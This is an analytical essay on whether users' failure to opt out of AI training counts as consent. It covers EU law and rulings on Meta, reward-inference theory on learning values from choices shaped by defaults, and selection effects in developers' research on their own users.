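Meta argued that it had a legitimate reason to train on this material, because its models needed varied data to understand European communities. It limited the training to adults' public posts, which users could make private, and offered everyone with an account a simple way to object. The Irish commission's list of improvements supports Meta's claim that it eventually took privacy seriously, though many of the improvements followed pressure from regulators.

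Asking for consent might have given Meta a less representative sample, perhaps without some of the dialects it wanted. A defender could cite this as a reason not to ask, but it doesn't show that the people in the data agreed.

The Norwegian Consumer Council objected that people who had posted on Facebook years earlier couldn't have expected Meta to use those posts for AI. Meta also hadn't published its full reasoning about how to weigh its interests against theirs, which made it harder for users to decide whether to object. WhatsApp users had received a notice suggesting that their interactions with Meta AI wouldn't be used to train it, but the linked terms said they could be.

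The argument about old posts is the strongest of these. Somebody who shared a joke with friends in 2012 had no reason to imagine a language model learning from it, so their decision to post it publicly is weak evidence of whether they would accept that use.

### What EU law means by consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and consent is one of the six it recognizes. Consent must be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's introductory text says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

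The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in 2019 in a case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. People entering the lottery saw a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies, which they could untick if they objected. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent. It reasoned that nobody could tell whether a person who did so had agreed, because they might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed it.

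This is close to the argument about opt-out rates in earlier sections, but the court was deciding whether the company could show that each entrant had agreed to cookies, not estimating how many objected. The company couldn't show that anyone had agreed just because they had left the box untouched.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI training toggle that is on by default. Even if every user had to pass a screen showing the toggle, a user who clicked straight through would not have given consent under EU law.

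### Training without consent

A company that can't get consent, or doesn't want to ask for it, can rely on legitimate interest instead. It has to identify a lawful purpose and show both that it needs the data for that purpose and that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own interest.

People can then object for reasons related to their particular situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Meta's form went beyond this minimum by letting people object without giving a reason.

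The weighing must favor the company before anyone objects, and the number of objections isn't part of the test. A low objection rate, such as 2%, can't justify a use of data that was unjustified at the start.

Australia makes a similar distinction. Salinger Privacy's *Why opt out consent is an oxymoron* (2018) notes that the country's guidelines for research on people allow an "opt out approach" in some cases, but make clear that this isn't consent.

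### Regulators and courts

In September 2024, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, how these rules apply to AI models. In its opinion that December, the board accepted that legitimate interest could be a basis for training, but left regulators to judge each case. It told them to consider what uses of their data people could reasonably expect, and warned that telling people about a use doesn't by itself mean they can reasonably expect it. It also suggested safeguards, such as waiting between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts.

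Meta's revised plan included much of this. In a statement on May 21, 2025, the Irish commission described the changes and let the rollout proceed, but it did not find that users had consented or rule permanently that the training was lawful. It asked Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards were working.

Two days later, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne reached a similar result, refusing a request from a consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia to stop the training. After a preliminary examination, the court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and couldn't achieve it equally well by less intrusive means. It gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private.

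The ruling supports Meta's argument, but only to a limited extent. The court was deciding an urgent application, without a full trial. It counted the ability to object as reducing the harm to users, but it didn't treat users who hadn't objected as having agreed.

In August 2025, an appeal court in Schleswig rejected another urgent application, from a Dutch foundation, because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency. The decision is therefore not evidence that the training was lawful or unlawful.

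### The digital omnibus

The EU may soon write this legal basis for AI into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes with an article that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted at first. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that their draft rejected the article, although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it on condition that it came with safeguards.

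The governments changed course in the position they agreed on October 21. It contains a new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest for AI instead of consent. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people affected, and the right to object would apply whatever legal basis it used. Sensitive data, such as health information, could appear in training data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

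noyb's *AI* (2026) criticizes the same text, arguing that it would make the interests of AI companies prevail almost automatically and that its reference to objections adds nothing because the right to object already exists. If noyb is right, the weighing of interests would become a formality, and most people's only real protection would be an objection form that many of them never hear about.

The governments were stricter about cookies. They would keep the general rule that websites need consent for tracking, and would require websites to let people refuse with one click. A website would therefore need someone's consent to follow them from page to page, while an AI company could train on their posts unless they objected.

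None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree: one refuses any compromise on data protection, and the other wants real deregulation. They had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating with the governments until it does. In late November, campaigners were still appealing to legislators to change course (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

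### Lawful without consent

Even if the Parliament accepts the governments' text and a court confirms that Meta's training was lawful, users who didn't object wouldn't have consented. Legitimate interest is a legal basis for using data without consent, so a company that relies on it can't also cite its users' silence as consent.

A lack of consent doesn't prove that the training was wrong or that users opposed it. Societies allow many useful things without asking everyone affected, and someone could defend AI training as one of them. They would have to argue that the benefits justify it and that the safeguards are adequate, and a low opt-out rate can't establish either.

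The right to object can be valuable even if only a small share of people use it. If 1% of the roughly 274 million people in the EU who use Meta's services objected, about 2.7 million people would keep their posts out of future training. Some of them might have strong reasons, such as a stalker, a custody dispute or an illness they once discussed in public.

People who don't object also benefit from being able to object later. They may be content with training now but change their minds after a leak or a new policy. More than a million patients in England did so within a month when a plan for their health records became news. For this protection to work, people have to be able to find the form when they want it, and the company has to honor their objection. Neither condition depends on how many people have used the form so far.

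## Can AI systems infer human values from choices shaped by defaults?

AI systems can infer something about human values from choices shaped by defaults, but only if their designers build in an assumption about how strongly defaults affect people, because the choices alone don't show this. If the designers ignore the default and 95% of users leave a switch alone, the system will interpret this as 95% approval, and data from more users will only increase its confidence in that figure.

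Reward inference is the task of estimating what people value from their behavior. It's hard to write down everything a person cares about, so researchers have a system observe what the person does and estimate a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for them. The best-known version is inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behavior to the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a given reward. An assistant that managed somebody's email and shopping could learn from thousands of their choices, many of them made on screens with a default, so the problem of interpreting the training toggle also applies to many other choices.

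### Good choices with random mistakes

Nobody always picks the option they value most. Researchers usually allow for this with a rule called Boltzmann rationality, under which people pick better options more often but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the rule as:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(*β* × value of the option)

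The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power *x*. The factor *β* measures how reliably people choose what they value. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

A training toggle has only two options. Let *v* be how much more users value having training on than off, in units that make *β* equal to 1. Then:

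share who leave training on = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*v*))

If *v* is 0, half of users leave training on, and if *v* is 1, 73% do.

Under this rule, a majority never chooses the worse option. Random mistakes can pull the share choosing the better option down toward 50%, but not below it. A system that relies on the rule therefore excludes the possibility that 95% of users would leave a setting on even though they dislike it. A default pushes everyone in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel out as random mistakes do.

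Developers use the same rule to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts which one they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this is a binary logit model, which economists have long used for choices between two options. It also warns that when preferences differ between groups, fitting a single reward can implicitly decide how to weigh people against one another. A single value of *v* for all chatbot users would likewise hide a minority with strong objections.

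Comparing two answers involves no default, but wording may still affect the ratings. In a survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful some prompts were from 1 to 100. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the average rating by 17.7 points across two pairs of prompts, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. The survey justifies little beyond running a larger one.

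### Adding the pull of the default

To include the default in the rule, we can add a term *d* for how strongly it pulls people toward leaving the setting alone. It's easiest to write this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one share divided by the other:

ln(share who leave training on ÷ share who switch it off) = *v* + *d*

Suppose 5% of users opt out. The log-odds of opting out are ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about −2.94, so *v* + *d* = 2.94. The data give us the sum, but not how to divide it:

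| Pull of the default (*d*) | How much users favor training (*v*) | Share who would choose training with no default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 2.94 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1.06 | 26% |

The predicted opt-out rate is 5% in every row, but users favor training by 2.94 units if the default has no pull and oppose it by 1.06 units if the default has a pull of 4.

A pull of 4 would be large compared with the pulls in the studies from earlier sections. If we assume that defaults pull equally hard in both directions, the organ donation experiment and the American pension records both imply a pull of about 0.9, and the Afghan savings account with no employer match implies about 2.3. With a 5% opt-out rate, a pull of 0.9 would mean that 88% of users would choose training, and a pull of 2.3 would mean that 66% would.

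These figures are good news for AI companies, but participants in the organ donation and Afghan experiments had been told about the choice. Users who have never seen the toggle will leave training turned on no matter how strongly they object to it.

### Why behavior can't reveal values by itself

Logistic choice with a default is only one possible account of how people decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness.

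Even if the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be made to fit that behavior by pairing it with a suitable planner. To prove this, we can choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behavior.

Take someone who would refuse AI training under any default. At least four explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
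|---|---|
| Training off | Picks what they want |
| Training on | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing at all | Refuses automatically |
| To do exactly what they do | Picks what they want |

The second explanation is absurd, but the person's choices don't contradict it. Economists such as Goldin and Reck rule it out by assuming that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data.

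More observation can't resolve this ambiguity, because each explanation in the table already accounts for the choices in every situation. It can resolve some other ambiguities in reward inference. For example, a person who always walks to the nearest café might like its coffee or dislike walking, and we could find out which by watching them in a city where the good coffee is far away.

Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI system does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function the system can't rule out.

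### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists also face data that fit infinitely many theories, and they usually favor the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same approach would work for inferring human values. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

Choosing the shortest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't work as a way to infer what they want, partly because some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Once a program can reproduce the person's behavior, adding that the person wants nothing takes only a little more code.

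Second, we can reverse both parts of any explanation. Instead of saying that a person wants something and is fairly good at getting it, we can say that they want the opposite and are equally good at avoiding what they want. The reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

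Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational.

This part of their case is weaker and only a conjecture. Human behavior is complicated, so the true explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce that behavior. But the argument about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture. A strict believer in simplicity could object that the reversed version is slightly longer because it needs extra minus signs. That would be a weak basis for deciding what people want, particularly as such small differences can depend on the programming language.

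### What modest assumptions can do

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what behavior is sensible. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI system learn the rest from data.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some were short-sighted or overconfident, some gave in to temptation, and some also made random mistakes. An AI system had to work out from their movements where the rewards were.

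Showing the system many different grids didn't solve the problem, because people who sought the rewards and people who sought the opposite badly would move in the same way on all of them. The researchers therefore added one of two assumptions. One was that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and the other was that the system already knew the rewards on some grids. They then measured how much of the available reward the system could collect by acting on what it had inferred:

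| Approach | Share of the maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assume people choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assume people choose well with random mistakes | 80% |
| Learn people's biases, starting from near-perfect choice | About 86% |
| Learn people's biases from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn people's biases with neither assumption | 3% |

A single reasonable assumption raised performance from 3% to 86%. But the neural network that learned the biases also introduced errors. When people chose perfectly, it reached about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact model of perfect choice. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. However, the exact model reached only 9% when otherwise perfect choosers made random mistakes.

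These assumptions are harder to apply to opt-outs. If 95% of users don't opt out, a system that assumes people are fairly good at getting what they want would conclude that those users approve of training on their data. That assumption works in most of life, but we should doubt it when the opt-out setting is hard to find.

The second assumption is more promising. A developer could measure how much a default affects a choice where it already knows what people want, then apply that figure to the training toggle. But this assumes the effect is similar in both cases, and default effects vary greatly across contexts.

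Evidence about how someone decided can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may be trying to charm Bob, so she wants him to win and believes from his confident manner that he has an even stronger hand. The call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart if we knew whether she had been studying the cards or Bob's face.

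For a training toggle, a record of whether the user opened the notice would be similar evidence, but developers would still have to assume that users who opened the notice understood it.

### Trying more than one default

If a company tries both defaults on comparable groups of users, it can separate the two terms in the logistic rule:

log-odds of having training on when it starts on = *v* + *d*

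log-odds of having training on when it starts off = *v* − *d*

Averaging the two results cancels out the default's pull and leaves *v*. In the earlier example, 5% of users at both Company A and Company B opted out when training was on by default. When it was off by default, 10% opted in at Company A and 2% at Company B. This gives a *v* of 0.37 for Company A and −0.47 for Company B. The rule predicts that, without a default, 59% of Company A's users and 38% of Company B's would choose training.

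Unlike Goldin and Reck's formula, which covers only consistent choosers, this calculation covers all users. It does this by assuming that the default affects choices equally in both directions and that everyone's choices follow the same curve, so its answer is wrong if either assumption is wrong.

We can check the rule against the organ donation experiment. Under the opt-in default 42% consented, and under the opt-out default 82% did, so the rule predicts that 64% of people who had to choose would consent. In fact, 79% did. The groups were small, so chance could explain part of the gap, but the results hint that the default of not donating had the stronger effect. A system that assumed the two defaults had equally strong effects would have underestimated support by 15 percentage points.

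### Treating inattention as sensible

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assumption called resource rationality, which might suit defaults better. It treats apparent mistakes as the result of people making good use of limited time and attention. Someone who ignores a toggle may be sensibly saving their attention for things that seem more important. A system using this assumption could infer that the person expected little to be at stake, without inferring that they approved. It would also put more weight on decisions people made after longer thought.

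They think this approach may avoid the problem of reversed values because it starts by trying to interpret people as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann were more doubtful about related ideas, which they thought would be extremely difficult to put into practice. They also objected that explaining biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems would assume that human goals roughly match evolution's.

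Resource rationality is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a system needs, so using it doesn't contradict their theorem. The disagreement is over whether anyone can specify this assumption well enough.

### How accurate does the model of people have to be?

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can realistically remove every error from a model of human choice. It therefore matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors about what people value.

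In theory, AI systems may be unable to infer human values from these choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed model of people can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reached a similar theoretical result, but in its experiments, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of people improved, across several biases and environments.

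These findings are compatible because the theory describes what can happen in bad cases, while the experiments cover a limited set of typical ones. Better models are worth having, but a nearly correct model can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

In the logistic example, an error in the assumed pull of the default causes an error of the same size in *v*. If we underestimate the pull by 0.2, we overestimate *v* by 0.2. But what the company should do may depend on whether *v* is above or below zero, so when the estimate is close to zero, a small error about the default can reverse the decision. If the true pull is 3.0 and we assume 2.8, users seem to slightly favor training when they actually slightly oppose it.

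### Doing nothing as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose extending reward inference beyond deliberate choices by treating almost any human behavior as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. A designer has to specify which options the person could have chosen and what each one would mean for the robot's behavior. The system can then apply the Boltzmann rule.

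Suppose a person can switch off a robot while it is carrying out a task. If they switch it off, it stays where it is, and if they do nothing, it carries on. When the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they would rather it stopped than did whatever it was about to do.

The same approach can find information that nobody meant to leave. If the shoes in a hallway are neatly lined up, somebody probably took the trouble to do it. If a carpet looks untouched beside a worn path, people have probably been avoiding it. A robot that noticed these things could avoid making a mess without instructions.

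But the approach also makes silence informative, because it treats leaving the robot running as a choice to do nothing. Suppose a system initially assigns equal probability to a user favoring AI training by 2 units and opposing it by 2 units. Under the Boltzmann rule, a user who favors training leaves it on 88% of the time, and one who opposes it does so 12% of the time. If training is still on, the system should raise the probability that the user favors it from 50% to 88%.

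Jeon and colleagues also give a formula for combining several signals, which assumes that the signals are independent once we know what the person values. Inaction easily breaks this assumption, because someone who hasn't noticed the toggle on Monday probably won't have noticed it on Tuesday either. The later days therefore add almost no evidence. If the system counted each day that the toggle stayed on as a fresh choice, after a week it would put the odds that the user favors training at more than a million to one.

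They acknowledge a more basic risk. When a system doesn't show people a list of options, its designer has to guess which options those people had, and a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences.

### Options that people never saw

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, plainer and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

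A system makes the same mistake when the user has never seen the training toggle. It assumes the user could leave training on or switch it off, but the user knew of only one option. Someone with only one option will take it whatever they value, so leaving training on should not change the system's estimate of the user's values.

Continuing the earlier example, we can work out what the system should conclude if only some users notice the toggle, assuming that noticing has nothing to do with their attitude:

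| Share of users who notice the toggle | Chance that a user favors training if it is still on | Chance that a user favors training if they switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 12% |
| 40% | 60% | 12% |
| 14% | 53% | 12% |

If only 14% of users notice the toggle, leaving it on is almost no evidence of what a user wants, but switching it off is as informative as it would be if everyone had noticed, because only users who noticed it could have switched it off. A system that gives equal weight to action and inaction will therefore infer too much from users who did nothing.

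Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from different mistakes about a person's options. In their simulated grids, a person showed a robot a route to a goal past patches of lava. They calculated the robot's regret, which is how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

| Did the person have the best option? | Mistake in the robot's list of options | Average regret |
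|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | About 0 |
| No | Includes extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

Some mistakes did almost no harm, and negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The worst combination did about nine times as much harm as the next worst, and in one case the loss was nearly 25 points.

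A user who wants training but hasn't seen the toggle fits the second row, because the system wrongly treats their inaction as a choice but happens to reach the right conclusion. One who objects to training and hasn't seen it either fits the fourth row, where the average harm was moderate. But that average may be misleading for toggles. In the simulations, the person usually had several routes to choose from, so the robot could infer that they had rejected something even worse, which limited its error. A user who hasn't seen the toggle hasn't rejected anything. The system assumes that an objector considered both options and chose to allow training, so it infers the opposite of what they want.

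Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean toward assuming people had many options, because this was safer on average. That advice would backfire here because the error comes from including an option the user didn't know about. The researchers generated most of the option lists at random and acknowledge that real people's options don't arise that way.

Another of their suggestions, that the robot ask people which options they had, fits the problem better. The robot would have to ask without waiting for a warning sign. If someone does something the system had treated as impossible, the system can detect that its list of options was wrong and fall back on a cautious policy. Leaving a toggle alone never looks impossible, so the system gets no such warning when a user hasn't seen the toggle.

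### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

So far we have assumed that users have preferences about AI training and that the hard part is finding them out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that assumption. They call an approach "preferentist" when developers model people as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, then build AI systems to satisfy those preferences, for one person or added up across many.

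One objection to inferring values from preferences is that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. Suppose one user leaves training on because they want chatbots to get better at Welsh, and another because they believe the company removes their name from the data first. Both prefer to leave the setting on. If the company stopped removing names, only the second user would have a new reason to object, and a system that had learned only the two users' preferences couldn't predict that.

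They also argue that people often construct a preference from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, and that sometimes they can't. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom. They may not think either option is better, but they may not think the two are equally good either. A logistic rule can't represent this, because it has to give every user some value of *v*.

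Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as being a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Some human jobs already work this way. A doctor's receptionist should keep quiet about patients without first estimating how much each one values privacy. If the same were true of a chatbot, a low opt-out rate wouldn't settle what it could do with people's conversations.

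More recent work has extended the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reports that most rely heavily on preferences instead of defining values. It traces this reliance to the economic theory of revealed preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system that matches their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

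*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that designers set some principles in advance instead of relying only on observed behavior. For example, if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a system that copies them will also copy this mistake, and a rule against circular preferences would prevent that. A similar rule against rankings that depend on the preselected option would give no ranking for people who keep whichever option is preselected, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does.

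Defenders of preferences can reply that the alternatives give somebody else the power to decide what is good for people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticizes relying on preferences when AI systems help to shape them, but grants that relying on preferences protects pluralism, because economists don't have to judge what a good life is. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favors AI that supports human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and what should happen when an AI system's assessment conflicts with what a person says they want. A company that claimed to know its users' deeper values could decide that they would all want to contribute to better models, and ignore those who opted out.

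Pattison, at Vanderbilt University, defends preference-based alignment more directly. Critics say it has no fixed principles, makes trade-offs case by case and keeps changing. Pattison considers these strengths in a complicated world where people disagree. He argues that such methods produce measurable improvements by addressing obvious harms, without anyone having to define the ideal first. This works best when people can see the harm and complain about it. If a system mistakes inaction for approval, people may not report a problem, and the mistake would then go uncorrected.

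The influence of defaults is a stronger argument against inferring preferences from default settings than against relying on preferences at all. Someone can refuse to infer users' preferences from a setting they never changed precisely because they believe those preferences should decide whether a company trains on users' chats. The critics' case is stronger for users who have no settled view, because even a perfect model of human choice couldn't uncover a preference they don't have.

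## What happens when the developer designs the choice and learns from it?

A developer that designs its own opt-out screen can lower the opt-out rate without changing what anyone wants. It then trains on data from the users who did not opt out, and may study only those users to learn how people use its product. Research on social media feeds and AI ratings suggests that companies can misread behavior they helped shape, even when they want to please their users.

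### The incentive to lower the rate

A developer can't train on the future chats of users who opt out, so it gets more data when fewer people do. Suppose a company with 100 million users tests two training notices on randomly chosen groups. The opt-out rate is 8% with the first notice and 5% with the second. If managers judge the team running the test by how much data it collects, the team will choose the second notice, and the company can train on the chats of three million more people.

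Random assignment means the two groups had similar views before they saw the notices. The second notice might have explained training better and calmed some mistaken fears, or it might have put the refusal behind an extra click, a change that cut cookie rejections by about two-thirds. Either could produce the same three-point fall, so the team couldn't tell from the fall alone which had happened.

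A team can manipulate users without meaning to. If it tests twenty notices and always keeps the one with the fewest opt-outs, it may well end up with one that makes opting out hard, even if each designer only wanted a tidier screen. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

Companies also have reasons to make refusing easy: to satisfy regulators, avoid bad press and keep users' trust. Meta simplified its European objection form, and Anthropic put its setting on a screen that users had to pass. A company's incentive to keep opt-outs low therefore doesn't prove that it designed its screen to do so. But if a company cites a low opt-out rate as a sign of approval, it should also report what other screens it tried and the results.

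### Who drops out of the data

A low overall opt-out rate can hide a high rate among some users. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and 10,000 of them regularly discuss their health. If 2,000 of those people opt out, along with 3,000 of the other 90,000, the overall rate is 5%, but the developer loses training data from 20% of the users who regularly discuss their health.

These numbers are invented, and the companies haven't published who opts out. People with sensitive problems have an obvious reason to opt out, but so do programmers who work with confidential code. The screen's design could also affect who opts out, since the design of the Facebook data experiment influenced which kinds of people shared their data.

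The gap that opt-outs leave in the training data is most awkward when the developer wants to learn what users think about privacy. If it searched that data for complaints about AI training, it would find few from the people who objected strongly enough to opt out.

### Do people act differently when they know?

The people who stay may also behave differently once they know about the training. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they think are unfair.

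In the first experiment, 217 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told roughly half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The others heard nothing about training. The people who knew about the training rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) but responded to the fairer ones much as the others did.

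They may simply have been training the AI to treat them better later. So a second experiment, with 339 people, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and more often than people who knew nothing about training.

Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants at most 15 cents, because they were paid only 5% of the amount from one random round. People might be less principled with more at stake. Still, the effect seems robust within this game. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to teach an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the change persisted after the training ended.

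*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested a setup closer to a consent screen. Some participants could choose whether to opt in to training, and some could read about how their choices would train an AI for future players. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading detailed explanations as brief ones, and their behavior changed about as much.

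Since the readers in 2026 chose to read, they may have cared more about fairness to begin with. We can't tell how much of the 2026 difference came from the information and how much from the sort of person who reads it. This can't explain the 2023 results, because the researchers decided at random who would hear about the training.

The high opt-in rate is some evidence that people will agree to training when asked. However, the participants were sharing their decisions about a few dollars, which most people would not consider private.

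If chatbot users react in a similar way, two people with training switched on could supply quite different data. One may not know that the company keeps anything, while the other avoids embarrassing subjects or tries to teach the model something. That teaching can be malicious, as in 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist and the company shut it down within 16 hours of its launch.

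When people know their choices will train an AI and give up money to make it fairer, they show the developer what they think it should learn, while people who don't know about the training show only what they would settle for. The informed behavior is therefore evidence too, not just a distortion. A developer could reasonably want either kind, but it has a problem if it mixes the two and can't tell them apart.

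### A study of ChatGPT without the people who opted out

OpenAI's research on its own users shows how an opt-out can shape what a company learns. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. Automated classifiers sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them.

The paper describes its sample as "representative", but it excludes everyone who had opted out of training. It also excludes users who gave their age as under 18, signed-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. The paper discloses these exclusions, and leaving out people who opted out is defensible because someone who has refused training might not want OpenAI to analyze their messages for a research paper either.

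How much the exclusion matters depends on the finding. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work. If people who opted out sent 5% of all messages, and all of those were about work, the true figure would still be 69%.

Smaller topics are much more sensitive. The study found that 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. If half of the missing messages were about programming, then:

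true share = 0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 6.5%

That is about one and a half times the published figure. The same problem could affect the study's finding that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, since people might opt out or delete a conversation to keep those subjects private. A low opt-out rate makes the broad findings fairly reliable, but estimates of rare uses can still be wrong if those uses are closely linked to opting out.

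Yin (2026) found that the results of other research can also depend heavily on which users are in the data. Yin used data from AI platforms to estimate how employment had changed since ChatGPT appeared. Switching to another platform's data, with the same method, changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business data from a single company gave estimates in opposite directions. Opt-outs didn't cause these differences, but the differences show that it is risky to treat the users in a dataset as typical of everyone.

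### When more use means less satisfaction

Companies also learn from what people do inside their products, and often treat clicks and time spent as signs of what users like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can go wrong even for a platform that only wants its users to be happy. They describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

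Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. The user looks at one post or video after another. After each one, there is a probability *q* that the considered self still wants more. While it does, each item is worth *v* on average, against a value of *W* for doing something else. Once the considered self has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on anyway, with probability *p* at each step. Then:

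average number of items per session = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

average benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time when they would rather have left. The considered self can foresee this and will stay away altogether if the total benefit would be negative. Here are some invented cases, in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

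| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the platform sees sessions of the same length, but the user gains nine times as much from one as from the other. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits.

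In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a little more compulsive content can leave the user better off, at least up to a point, if it's also more enjoyable. One could object to treating the considered self as the real one, since people sometimes enjoy an evening that they had planned to spend more sensibly. But in the model, some conflict between the two selves is enough to make time spent an unreliable guide.

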